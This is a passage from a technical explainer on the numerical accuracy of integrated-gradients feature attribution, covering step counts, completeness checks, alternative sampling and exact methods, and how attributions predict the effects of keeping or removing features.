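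For current language models, the nearest thing to a measurement is an estimate of the Hessian at a single point rather than along a path. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) add a vector to the activations of a hidden layer and estimate the Hessian of the loss with respect to that vector. They do this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral). The loss is the negative log probability of one chosen token, averaged over 12 prompts. They approximate each Hessian–vector product by the difference between two nearby gradients, and 40 rounds of this take about 40 seconds per layer on one graphics card.

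The curvature was very uneven. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the largest eigenvalue was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest in absolute value. The real range is probably wider, since 40 rounds can't find the smallest of about 4,000 eigenvalues. The added vectors were average differences between activations, so they somewhat resemble $\Delta$ for a hidden layer. Only 1–5% of their squared length lay in the 15 directions of greatest curvature, and outside those directions the curvature was typically at most a quarter of the maximum. For such a vector, $L\|\Delta\|^2$ overstates $|\Delta^\top H\Delta|$ by a factor of at least three. If differences between a real input and its baseline behave in the same way, the curvature along $\Delta$ will predict the required step count much better than the spectral norm does.

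## Checking the total and reducing the error

The Hessian bounds usually give step counts far higher than necessary, so people find a step count by trial. By completeness, the attributions should add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which can be computed by evaluating the network at the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$. According to Swain and Singhi, the 2017 paper recommends that developers add steps until the attributions sum to within 5% of this difference. The individual attributions can still be wrong when the total is correct, so they need a separate check.

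### The procedure

1. Compute the attributions with a moderate step count, say $m = 50$, and compute $F(x)$ and $F(x')$.
2. Divide the completeness gap by $|F(x) - F(x')|$. If the result is above 5%, double $m$ and repeat.
3. Once it is below 5%, double $m$ again and compare every attribution with its previous value. Stop when the changes are too small to affect the conclusion.

Doubling the number of steps $m$ in the right-endpoint sum requires only $m$ new gradients, because the points $k/m$ are all among the points for $2m$ steps. Starting with 50 steps and doubling until 400 therefore takes 400 gradients in total, including the first 50. The trapezoid rule can reuse its gradients in the same way. The midpoint rule can reuse them if $m$ is tripled but not if it is doubled, and Gauss–Legendre rules need almost entirely new gradients.

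The changes in step 3 also give an estimate of the remaining error. With the right-endpoint sum on a smooth network, doubling $m$ roughly halves the error, so the remaining error is about as large as the last change. In the running example, the attribution of $x_2$ is 3.2 with 15 steps and 3.1 with 30. The last change is 0.1, and the remaining error is also 0.1, since the exact value is 3. With the midpoint or trapezoid rule, doubling $m$ cuts the error to about a quarter, so the remaining error is about a third of the last change.

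Many conclusions depend only on which features rank highest. The order of two features is fairly reliable if their attributions differ by more than their estimated errors combined. For an image, it's simpler to compare the lists of the top hundred pixels at $m$ and $2m$ steps.

If the gap stops shrinking while it is still large, more steps won't help. The code may be attributing a probability but comparing the sum with a difference of logits. Dropout may still be on, so every call evaluates a slightly different network. The code may be averaging gradients at unevenly spaced points without weighting them. In a mixture-of-experts model, the cause can be a jump in the output where the routing changes.

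### What the gap measures

Feng and colleagues prove that the gap is the numerical error of the total. The total is a single integral of $\varphi(\alpha)$, the rate at which the output changes along the path.

There is one integral for each feature, however. If $e_i$ is the error in the attribution of feature $i$, then

$$\text{gap} = \Big|\sum_i e_i\Big| \le \sum_i |e_i| .$$

Positive and negative errors partly cancel in the sum on the left, so the gap is only a lower bound on the summed absolute feature errors. Swain and Singhi acknowledge this but still use the gap to measure accuracy, arguing that very inaccurate attributions will, on average, leave a large gap even after some cancellation. That is reasonable for an average over 40,000 images, but the gap for a single image is a poor guide to the accuracy of its attributions.

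The cancellation can be complete, as it was for $x_1^2 - x_2^2$. Adding a third feature gives an example whose total isn't zero: $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_3$ rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline $(0,0,0)$ and the input $(1,1,1)$. The gradient at the point $\alpha$ is $(2\alpha, -2\alpha, 1)$, and the right-endpoint sum gives:

| Steps | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
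| 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | −1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| exact | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With one step, two of the three attributions are twice their correct size and the gap is zero.

The ranking can be wrong too. If the last term is $1.5x_3$ instead of $x_3$, $x_3$ should rank first with 1.5, ahead of $x_1$ with 1. A one-step approximation ranks $x_1$ first with 2, and the gap is still zero.

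Step 3 of the procedure reveals both mistakes, because going from one step to two moves $x_1$ from 2 to 1.5. But it's possible to fool both checks at once. Let

$$F = \sigma(40x_1 - 10) - \sigma(40x_2 - 10) + x_3,$$

again from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$. The exact attributions are very nearly 1, −1 and 1. Each sigmoid does almost all its rising near $\alpha = 0.25$. With one step and with two, every point misses that stretch, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get attributions within 0.001 of zero both times. The attributions look stable and the gap is zero. Plotting the output along the path doesn't help either, because the two sigmoids cancel and the plot is a straight line. With three steps, $x_1$ gets 0.44 and $x_2$ gets −0.44, and the problem is obvious. It is therefore worth starting from a reasonably large $m$ and trying at least one step count that isn't a multiple of it.

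### When the total is near zero

The relative gap divides by $F(x) - F(x')$, so it becomes useless when the input and the baseline have nearly the same score. For $F = x_1^2 - x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the total is 0. With $m$ steps, the attributions are $1 + 1/m$ and $-1$, so the gap is $1/m$, but the relative gap is infinite for every $m$.

In such cases it's better to use the absolute gap, as Feng and colleagues do, and compare it with a suitable reference value. One option is the sum of the absolute attributions. With 100 steps in this example, that sum is 2.01, and the gap of 0.01 is half a percent of it. Another option is the smallest change in the output that would matter to the user, such as the margin between the two highest logits. The check on individual attributions still works because it doesn't divide by the total.

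Small totals also distort averages over a dataset. If 99 inputs have a relative gap of 1% and the hundredth has a tiny total and a relative gap of 5,000%, the mean is 51%. The median and the share of inputs with a relative gap above 5% describe such a dataset better.

A total near zero may also mean that the baseline or score is a poor fit for the user's question. If the baseline scores as high as the input, there is almost no difference to attribute, and the attributions mostly describe influences that cancel out. A different baseline, or the difference between two logits as the score, may be more informative.

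### Making the total exact without making the attributions exact

Multiplying every attribution by the same factor closes the gap but can make individual attributions less accurate. For $F = x_1^2 + x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the exact attributions are 1 and 1. One step gives 2 and 1, which sum to 3 instead of 2. Multiplying by 2/3 gives 1.33 and 0.67. This corrects the total, but the attribution of $x_2$, which was exact, is now too low by a third. Rescaling also removes the evidence of the error unless the gap is recorded first.

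A method called IDGI has an exact total built in. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, start from the idea that only movement in the direction of the gradient changes the output, so that any other part of a step adds noise to the attributions. At each step from a point $x_j$ to the next point $x_{j+1}$, their algorithm computes the gradient $g$ at $x_j$ and the change in output $d = F(x_{j+1}) - F(x_j)$. It then adds

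$$\frac{g_i^2}{g \cdot g}\, d$$

to the attribution of feature $i$. The fractions sum to 1, so each step hands out exactly $d$, and the steps together hand out exactly $F(x) - F(x')$. This holds for any number of steps. In the running example, with a total of 8:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDGI, 1 step | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| IDGI, 2 steps | 7.24 | 0.76 | 8 |
| IDGI, limit of many steps | 6.81 | 1.19 | 8 |
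| Integrated gradients, exact | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The gap is zero in every row, so it can't be used to judge how many steps IDGI needs. IDGI also converges to a different limit from integrated gradients, because the factor $\Delta_i$ is gone and the gradient is squared. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2 + x_3$, the attributions converge to about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44. Raising $x_2$ lowers the output by 1, yet $x_2$ gets the same positive attribution as $x_1$, because a square is never negative and the total rises at every step. The attributions also depend on units. If $x_2$ in the running example is recorded in units a tenth as large, so that its value is 30 instead of 3, its attribution falls from 1.19 to about 0.01. This matters little for pixels, which share a scale, but a lot for a table of ages and incomes.

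Yang and colleagues acknowledge that IDGI violates linearity. They say their aim was cleaner heat maps, not lower numerical error, and by the usual tests they succeeded. One such test, the insertion score, restores an image's pixels in order of attribution and averages the probability of the class along the way. With 200 steps, IDGI raised this score for all 11 ImageNet classifiers they tried, for example from 0.348 to 0.478 for Inception-v3. I would treat IDGI as a separate attribution method that uses the same gradients.

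### Step counts in practice

More recent papers on image classifiers mostly stay within the range of 20 to 300 calls that Sundararajan and colleagues mentioned in 2017. In *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), Walker, Jha and colleagues describe 50 calls as a common choice and use that number with Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch.

Fifty steps can be too few. Swain and Singhi found that 128 evenly spaced points still left an average relative gap above 5% on Inception-v3. They used a one-sided sum, and a more accurate rule may need fewer points, so it is worth checking both the number of steps and the rule when relying on a library's default settings.

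Language models seem to need more steps. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used integrated gradients to find the words that most influenced a model's answer. They tried nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on 100 examples from each of three datasets, with the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as the baseline. For Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the completeness gap barely changed beyond about 500 steps. For Qwen2.5 7B it fluctuated more and fell more slowly, so they used 1,000. They suspect that a difference in architecture is the cause but did not test this.

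These numbers are hard to transfer to another setting. Wang and Atanasova chose the point where the average gap levelled off, which is a different criterion from requiring a gap below 5% on each input. They also needed only the five highest-scoring words, so they could have checked directly whether increasing the step count changed those words. The top five may well stop changing long before the gap does, or some time after it if errors cancel in the total.

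Each output token needs its own attribution, so explaining a 100-token answer at 500 steps takes 50,000 gradients. Wang and Atanasova say this amount of computation limits the method's use with large models.

### Placing the points where the gradient changes

One can also reduce the error bound by moving points instead of adding them. The bound for unevenly spaced points, $\tfrac12\sum_k C_k h_k^2$, is smallest when the intervals are short where the curvature is high. For a large number of points, the best density is proportional to the square root of the curvature. Suppose the curvature is 100 on one tenth of the path and 1 on the rest. Then about half the points should go in that tenth, which reduces the bound to a third of its value for evenly spaced points.

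Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, chooses the points once per network. They measured the average curvature on 200 images and used it in a numerical search for the set of points that minimises the error bound. Every later image uses the same set. The preparation takes about as much computation as attributing the 200 images. The method doesn't restrict the architecture, but a new network or a new kind of path needs new points. It also relies on the images having similar curvature profiles, as the ImageNet photographs did.

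The average relative gaps on Inception-v3 were:

| Path | Points | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | even | 0.708 | 0.374 | 0.166 | 0.066 |
| Straight line | RiemannOpt | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.123 | 0.065 |
| Blur IG | even | 0.886 | 0.554 | 0.268 | 0.114 |
| Blur IG | RiemannOpt | 0.269 | 0.123 | 0.058 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | even | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.725 | 0.612 |
| Guided IG | RiemannOpt | 0.666 | 0.731 | 0.711 | 0.610 |

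The gain is largest for Blur IG, whose integrand changes mostly near the end of the path, where the image is almost sharp. It does as well with 16 chosen points as with 64 evenly spaced ones. Guided IG hardly benefits, and its gap is above 60% even with 128 points. Swain and Singhi suggest this is because Guided IG builds its path as it goes, so moving the points also moves the path, which their derivation doesn't allow for.

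On the straight line, RiemannOpt's advantage shrinks as points are added. It cuts the gap by 43% with 16 points but by less than 2% with 128. The bound doesn't predict this, since the best spacing improves it by the same factor for any large number of points. This may be because the gap is a poor measure here. With evenly spaced points, the errors where $\varphi$ rises and where it falls largely cancel in the total, as they did for the steep sigmoid. Uneven spacing weights the two parts differently, so they cancel less completely. The individual attributions may therefore have improved more than the gap suggests, but the paper doesn't measure them directly. Applying the trapezoid rule to the same points would remove this leading error on a smooth network, but would require one more gradient.

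Walker and colleagues choose the points separately for each image. Their adaptive sampling first evaluates only the output at $N$ evenly spaced points, then distributes $M$ gradient evaluations among the intervals in proportion to how much the output rises in each. They recommend $N = M$, so 50 steps require 50 gradient evaluations plus about 50 forward passes. In one of their examples, 31 of the 50 gradient evaluations fall in the first fifth of the path, where the logit rises from 0 to 7.2.

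This suits the attribution method they propose, Integrated Decision Gradients, which weights each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i F(x' + \alpha\Delta)\; \varphi(\alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

Stretches of the path where the output is flat contribute nothing, so they can be skipped without harm. For one image, 50 adaptive steps gave a heat map as good as 600 evenly spaced steps did. On ResNet-101, the adaptive method scored 0.592 on an insertion test, compared with 0.498 for integrated gradients.

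Walker and colleagues' method does not satisfy completeness, although they state that it does. Summing the formula over the features gives the integral of $\varphi^2$ instead of $\varphi$. In the running example, the attributions are 46 and 30, which sum to 76 instead of 8. Doubling the network's output would quadruple the attributions. The proof in their appendix changes the variable of integration from $\alpha$ to the output, and the extra weight then cancels against the factor $d\alpha/dF$. A path integral in the new variable needs that factor, because it is part of the rate at which each feature changes. Without completeness, a user has no known total to check the sum against and has to rely on whether the attributions have stopped changing.

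Adaptive sampling is riskier for integrated gradients itself. Miglani and colleagues found that in Inception-v3, only a tenth of the logit's rise occurs in the last 72% of the path. With 50 intervals and 50 gradients ($N = M = 50$), the 36 intervals in that stretch would share about five gradients. If the logit rises evenly there, each interval's share is 0.14 of a gradient, which the algorithm rounds to zero. It would then ignore the whole stretch, including its large positive and negative attributions, yet the total would fall by only about a tenth.

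The result would be close to the truncated path that Miglani and colleagues recommended, and the scores Walker and colleagues reported are consistent with this. On ResNet-101, adaptive sampling raised the insertion score of integrated gradients from 0.513 to 0.532 and lowered the deletion score, where lower is better, from 0.167 to 0.146. In a separate test, the truncated path scored 0.535 on insertion and 0.148 on deletion. The comparison is rough because plain integrated gradients scored somewhat differently in the two tests, but the improvement may come from leaving out part of the integral rather than computing it more accurately. Giving every interval at least one gradient would avoid the problem.

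### Networks that allow an exact answer

If a network is piecewise linear and we know where the path crosses the kinks, we can compute the integral exactly by taking one gradient per piece of the path and averaging them, weighted by the length of each piece.

ExactLine (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) computes the integral exactly for piecewise linear networks. According to Swain and Singhi, it needs about 14,000 gradients per image for large models, roughly a hundred times as many as an ordinary sum with 128 steps. That may be worthwhile for producing reference values to test rules that use fewer gradients. Swain and Singhi also write that it can't handle Inception-v3, ResNet or vision transformers. They are right about transformers, because attention and layer normalisation aren't piecewise linear. But the standard versions of Inception-v3 and ResNet use batch normalisation, which is a fixed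 linear map after training, so their logits are piecewise linear, although their probabilities aren't because of the softmax.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, reduce the cost to a single gradient by changing the network. If a network has only linear layers, ReLU units and max or average pooling, and no bias terms, then multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its logits by the same number. More generally, suppose $F(\alpha x) = \alpha^k F(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$, with $k \ge 1$. Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$. With a zero baseline, the path consists of the points $\alpha x$, and

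$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\, \partial_i F(x) \int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}\, d\alpha = \frac{x_i\, \partial_i F(x)}{k} .$$

For a network without biases, $k = 1$ and integrated gradients equals the gradient times the input. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ also has $k = 1$. Its gradient at $(1,3)$ is $(1, 0)$, which gives attributions of 1 and 0, the same as the full integral. The one-unit network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ has two biases, and for $x > 1$ the gradient times the input is 0, while the full integral is 1.

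Hesse and colleagues trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without biases. They then measured how far gradient times input was from numerically integrated gradients:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Without | Difference from IG, with biases | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

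The loss of accuracy is small, though ResNet-50 makes about a fifth more errors. The remaining differences in the last column come from the numerical integration, which converged after about 128 steps.

The formula doesn't apply to sigmoids, softmax attention or probabilities, and the baseline has to be zero. If the preprocessing subtracts the average colour, a zero input is a uniform image of that colour. Removing the biases from a trained network changes the function it computes, so in practice the network has to be trained without them from the start. Hesse and colleagues mainly intend the method for training that penalises unwanted attributions, which requires computing new attributions at every step. For ResNet-50, they estimate that a sampling method with 32 gradients per image would take about 130 times as long as theirs.

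Feng and colleagues also design their polynomial graph network so that the integral can be computed exactly, but their method, APEX, works with any baseline. They replace each ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is a learned parameter, and replace normalisation with a learned scaling. With $L$ such blocks, $2^{L-1}$ Gauss–Legendre points give the exact attributions for a logit.

Four blocks need 8 points, but ten would need 512, and repeated squaring can also make the values inside the network grow very large. Feng and colleagues therefore use moderate depths. On five benchmarks, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary graph network's, and it was slightly higher on one. Training took up to eight times as many passes through the data.

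They also compared the exact attributions with ordinary integrated gradients at 50 points on the same polynomial networks. They replaced the highest-ranked nodes with shuffled features, or kept only those nodes, and measured the change in the predicted probability. The two sets of attributions scored almost the same. On these networks, the exact rule therefore does about as well with 8 gradients as ordinary integrated gradients does with 50, and the numerical error left at 50 points was too small to affect the test.

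## Predicting what happens when features are kept or removed

Completeness constrains only the sum of all the attributions, but people often use the sum over a few features to predict what happens when those features are kept or removed. These predictions can be badly wrong even when the integral is exact, because features interact. For example, if five words of a prompt have 80% of the total attribution, those words alone might produce much more or less than 80% of the change in the score, and deleting them might remove much more or less than 80% of it.

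For a set $S$ of features, the insertion effect is the change in output when the features in $S$ move from their baseline values to their input values and the rest stay at the baseline. The deletion effect is the drop in output when the features in $S$ move back to the baseline and the rest keep their input values. The subset error is the difference between the summed attributions of $S$ and either of these effects.

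### A bound for one feature

It helps to rescale every feature so that it runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input:

$$g(w) = F(x' + w \odot \Delta), \qquad 0 \le w_i \le 1,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. The weights $w$ fill a cube. At each corner, some features have their input values and the others their baseline values, so every insertion and deletion effect is a difference between two corners. The path of integrated gradients is the main diagonal, where all the weights equal the same number $t$. The slope of $g$ for feature $i$ is $\Delta_i\,\partial_i F$, so the attribution of feature $i$ is the average of $\partial_i g$ along the diagonal. The Hessian of $g$ has the entries

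$$G_{ij}(w) = \Delta_i \Delta_j \,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}.$$

Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, prove a bound on the subset error of a single feature. Write $\mathbf{1}_i$ for the corner where only feature $i$ has its input value. If $g$ has continuous second derivatives, then

$$\Big|\,\mathrm{IG}_i - \big(g(\mathbf{1}_i) - g(\mathbf{0})\big)\Big| \;\le\; \tfrac12 \max_{w}\Big|\sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}(w)\Big| .$$

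The proof compares two walks through the cube. The insertion effect is the integral of $\partial_i g$ along an edge, where feature $i$ rises from 0 to 1 and the others stay at 0. The attribution is the integral of the same slope along the diagonal. At time $t$, feature $i$ has weight $t$ on both walks, while the other features have weight 0 on the edge and $t$ on the diagonal. Raising the others together from 0 to $t$ leads from the first point to the second. On the way, the slope for feature $i$ changes at the rate $\sum_{j \neq i} G_{ij}$. If $K$ is the largest size of that sum, the two slopes differ by at most $Kt$, and integrating over $t$ gives

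$$\int_0^1 K t\, dt = \frac{K}{2}.$$

For $F = x_1x_2 + x_1$ from $(0,0)$ to $(2,3)$, the rescaled function is $g = 6w_1w_2 + 2w_1$, so $G_{12} = 6$ everywhere and the bound is 3. Inserting $x_1$ alone raises the output by 2, but the attribution of $x_1$ is 5, so the error is 3, equal to the bound.

### Sets of features, and deletion

The appendix of *Greedy PIG* covers sets of features only when the features don't interact. The general bound below extends the same argument but does not appear in the paper.

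Let all the features in $S$ have weight $a$ and all the others weight $b$, and let $C(a,b)$ be the sum of $G_{ij}$ at that point over all pairs with $i$ in $S$ and $j$ outside it. Write $A_S$ for the summed attributions of $S$, $I_S$ for its insertion effect and $D_S$ for its deletion effect. Comparing the same two kinds of walk gives

$$A_S - I_S = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^a C(a,b)\, db\, da .$$

The region of integration is a triangle with area 1/2, so the error is at most half the largest $|C|$.

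Completeness extends this bound to deletion. Let $R$ be the rest of the features and $T$ the total, $F(x) - F(x')$. Deleting $S$ leaves exactly $R$ inserted, so $D_S = T - I_R$. By completeness, $A_S = T - A_R$. Subtracting one from the other,

$$D_S - A_S = A_R - I_R .$$

The right side is the insertion error of $R$. Its bound involves the same pairs of features, since each pair has one member in $S$ and one in $R$, so the deletion error of $S$ is also at most half the largest $|C|$. This deletion error equals the integral of $C$ over the triangle where $b > a$. The two triangles make up the unit square, so $D_S - I_S$ is the integral of $C$ over the whole square.

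For a quadratic function, $C$ is constant and the two triangles contribute equally. The attribution of any set is then exactly halfway between its insertion effect and its deletion effect, as in the running example:

| Features | Insertion effect | Attribution | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| both | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Any method that gives $x_1$ a single attribution has this problem, because every number differs from at least one of the two effects, 2 and 8, by 3 or more. The midpoint, 5, has the smallest worst-case error. For other functions, integrated gradients may not give the midpoint, but its attribution still lies between the two effects if $C$ has the same sign over the whole square.

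Weak interactions can add up. With 100 features, a single feature forms 99 pairs with the others, while a set of 50 forms 2,500 pairs with the other 50. If no $|G_{ij}|$ exceeds 0.01, the bound is about 0.5 for the single feature and 12.5 for the set. The actual error is usually much smaller because positive and negative interactions cancel.

For a single set, measuring $I_S$ and $D_S$ is easier than using a bound, and takes only two calls to the network beyond those for the completeness check. A bound is more useful when there are too many sets to try, as with thirty features, which have more than a billion subsets.

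### More steps do not help

The error of the finite sum also has a bound that involves the Hessian, and in the rescaled coordinates the two bounds look deceptively similar:

| | Discretisation error of feature $i$ | Subset error of feature $i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | $\frac{1}{2m}\max\lvert\sum_j G_{ij}\rvert$ | $\frac12\max\lvert\sum_{j\ne i} G_{ij}\rvert$ |
| Where the maximum is taken | on the path | anywhere in the cube |
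| As $m$ grows | goes to zero | stays the same |

Only the first bound includes $G_{ii}$, the curvature of the output in feature $i$ itself, so either error can be zero while the other is large. For example, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has curvature but no interactions. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the right-endpoint sum overestimates each attribution by $1/m$, but each exact attribution equals both the insertion effect and the deletion effect.

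The opposite is true for $(x_1 - x_2)^2$. The gradient is zero everywhere on the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so one step gives the exact attributions, 0 and 0, and the completeness gap is zero. But inserting either feature alone raises the output by 1. Deleting either feature when both are present also raises it by 1, so the deletion effect is −1. On inputs of 0 and 1, this function is the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

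### Interactions away from the path

The subset bound depends on the whole cube because interactions off the path still affect the output when someone removes a feature. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$, the attributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0, but removing $x_2$ by setting it back to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, even though $x_2$ has zero attribution.

Neither feature changes the output alone, so both insertion effects are 0 and both deletion effects are 1. The attribution of $x_1$ equals its deletion effect, while that of $x_2$ equals its insertion effect. This follows from the two triangles. In the rescaled coordinates, the function is $\min(w_1, 3w_2)$, and the features interact only on the kink $w_1 = 3w_2$. With $S = \{x_1\}$, the kink lies entirely in the triangle where $a$ is larger than $b$, so it contributes 1 to $A_S - I_S$ and nothing to $D_S - A_S$.

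Kinks invalidate the subset bound for the same reason they invalidate the finite-sum bound. Software that samples second derivatives would compute a bound of 0 here, although the subset error is 1.

### Correlated and redundant features

Linear regression is a simpler setting in which attributions mislead. *Greedy PIG* attributes the quality of the fit, meaning the negative squared error, to the predictors, with the coefficients held at their fitted values. Suppose two predictors have the values $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ on two cases, and the outcomes are $(1,2)$. The best coefficients are −1 and 2, and they fit the outcomes exactly. Without predictors the squared error is 5, so the total to attribute is 5. The attributions are −1 for the first predictor and 6 for the second. Yet deleting the first predictor makes the fit worse, raising the squared error from 0 to 1. Its insertion effect is −3,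 because alone it predicts in the wrong direction, and −1 is the midpoint of −3 and 1. (The paper's closed formula for this case doesn't satisfy completeness. The correct attributions are half the slopes of $g$ at the baseline.)

The paper's second lemma covers redundant features. Suppose the output depends on $t$ of the features only through the largest of their weights, so that any one of them has the same effect as all of them together. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives these features equal attributions, but only if the software splits the gradient evenly among tied features. This is because their weights stay equal along the whole path, where the maximum is not differentiable.

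In $g = 0.9\max(w_1, w_2, w_3) + 0.2\,w_4$, the three copies get attributions of 0.3 each and $w_4$ gets 0.2. Inserting any copy alone raises the output by 0.9, but deleting any copy alone changes nothing. Keeping the two features with the highest attributions means keeping two copies, which gives an output of 0.9, while one copy and $w_4$ would give 1.1. Axiotis and colleagues warn that duplicating the top feature can fill the top of the ranking in this way. But with five copies instead of three, each gets 0.18, so $w_4$ ranks first although it matters much less than the information in the copies.

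### Greedy PIG

Greedy PIG (path integrated gradients) handles redundancy by computing integrated gradients in rounds. The first round is ordinary integrated gradients. The algorithm then selects the features with the highest attributions and fixes them at their input values. The next round integrates from this new starting point to the input, so only the remaining features change. In the example with three copies, the first round selects one copy. Fixing that copy keeps the maximum at 1 from then on, so the other two copies get attributions of 0 and the second round selects $w_4$.

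Each feature keeps the attribution from the round that selected it. In the running example, $x_1$ gets 5 in the first round. In the second, $x_2$ moves from 0 to 3 with $x_1$ fixed at 2, and $x_2$ gets 6. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, $x_1$ gets 1 in the first round and $x_2$ gets 1 in the second, which corrects its misleading score of zero. The scores no longer satisfy completeness, because they sum to 11 instead of 8 in the first example and to 2 instead of 1 in the second.

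The paper takes the idea from subset selection, which means finding the $k$ elements that maximise some function of the set. Greedily adding one element at a time has a guarantee if every element adds less when more of the others are already present. In terms of the Hessian, this holds when no $G_{ij}$ with $i \ne j$ is positive. The running example doesn't meet this condition because $G_{12} = 6$. Axiotis and colleagues leave open which conditions are realistic for neural networks.

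The test of Greedy PIG used 1,466 ImageNet photographs, the classifier MobileNetV2 and a uniform grey baseline. For each image, it kept only the $k$ highest-ranked values, turned the rest grey, and recorded the probability of the class that the network had originally predicted. The score is the median, over images, of the area under the curve of this probability against $k$. Greedy PIG ran for 100 rounds of 20 steps, which takes as many gradients as the 2,000 steps used for ordinary integrated gradients.

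| Method | Area under the probability curve |
|---|---|
| Blur IG | 0.190 |
| Guided IG | 0.262 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.264 |
| Integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies | 0.443 |
| Greedy PIG | 0.849 |

On ResNet50, the scores were 0.926 for Greedy PIG and 0.394 for integrated gradients.

These differences are huge, but the test measures what Greedy PIG optimises. In each round, Greedy PIG looks for the values that most increase the class probability when the unselected values start out grey, and the paper defines the quality of an attribution by the same curve. In one picture of a tabby cat, keeping a tenth of the values gave a probability of 0.997 with Greedy PIG and 0.00003 with integrated gradients. That shows Greedy PIG is good at finding a small set of values that produces the label, but not that the network relied on those values in the full photograph. The comparison also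 puts integrated gradients at a disadvantage because it ranks values by their absolute attributions, so values that lower the class probability are added early. Greedy PIG didn't have this problem because it returned no negative attributions in practice.

The paper's other tests measure things less closely tied to what Greedy PIG optimizes, and its gains are smaller. One test used 25 images, each a grid of four photographs from different classes, and checked whether most of the top 15,000 values for a class fell in the correct quarter. Greedy PIG succeeded in 83% of cases and integrated gradients in 66%. In another test, each method chose features for a network that predicts clicks on online advertisements, and new networks were then trained on only those features. With 10 features, the validation loss was 0.4627 for Greedy PIG with five steps per round and 0.4641 for integrated gradients.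 With 30 features, the losses were 0.4509 and 0.4533.

### Measuring the interactions

Greedy PIG produces a better ranking for one purpose but doesn't reveal which features interact. Integrated Hessians, the method that *Explaining Explanations* proposes, does this by applying integrated gradients to its own output. The attribution of feature $i$ is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much each feature $j$ contributed to it. For two different features, the answer is

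$$\Gamma_{ij} = \Delta_i\Delta_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\;\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha\beta\Delta\big)\, d\alpha\, d\beta .$$

The numbers form a symmetric table. By completeness, row $i$ sums to the attribution of feature $i$, and the whole table sums to $F(x) - F(x')$. The diagonal entry $\Gamma_{ii}$ is whatever remains of feature $i$'s attribution after subtracting the other entries in its row. In the running example:

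| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| $x_2$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

A feature's diagonal entry can include part of its interactions, although the paper calls it the main effect with interactions subtracted. Here $x_2$ affects the output only through the product $x_1x_2$, yet its diagonal entry is 1.5. The product equals 6 at the input, and applying integrated gradients twice halves it twice, which puts 1.5 in each of the four cells and so half of the interaction on the diagonal.

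With that in mind, the table can help predict subset effects. For a quadratic function $\Gamma_{ij}$ is exactly $G_{ij}/4$, so

$$I_S = A_S - 2\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \notin S}\Gamma_{ij}, \qquad D_S = A_S + 2\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \notin S}\Gamma_{ij}.$$

For $x_1$ this gives $5 - 3 = 2$ and $5 + 3 = 8$, the correct effects. The same table predicts both effects for every subset. For other functions these formulas are only approximations, because $\Gamma$ depends on second derivatives along the path and not elsewhere in the cube. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$, the table's $(x_1, x_1)$ entry is 1 and the rest are 0, so it shows no interaction between the features, even though either one alone gives an output of 0. Averaging over many baselines, as the paper recommends, helps because some of the paths cross the kink at $x_1 = x_2$.

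For ReLU networks, the paper replaces each ReLU in the trained network with softplus and computes the interactions of that network instead.

In a sentiment classification example, DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98% confidence, while a convolutional network classified it as negative with 98% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network's interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Several negative adjectives about the same noun interacted positively, because each adds less when the others are present. Because they are partly redundant, deleting one would probably change the prediction less than its attribution suggests.

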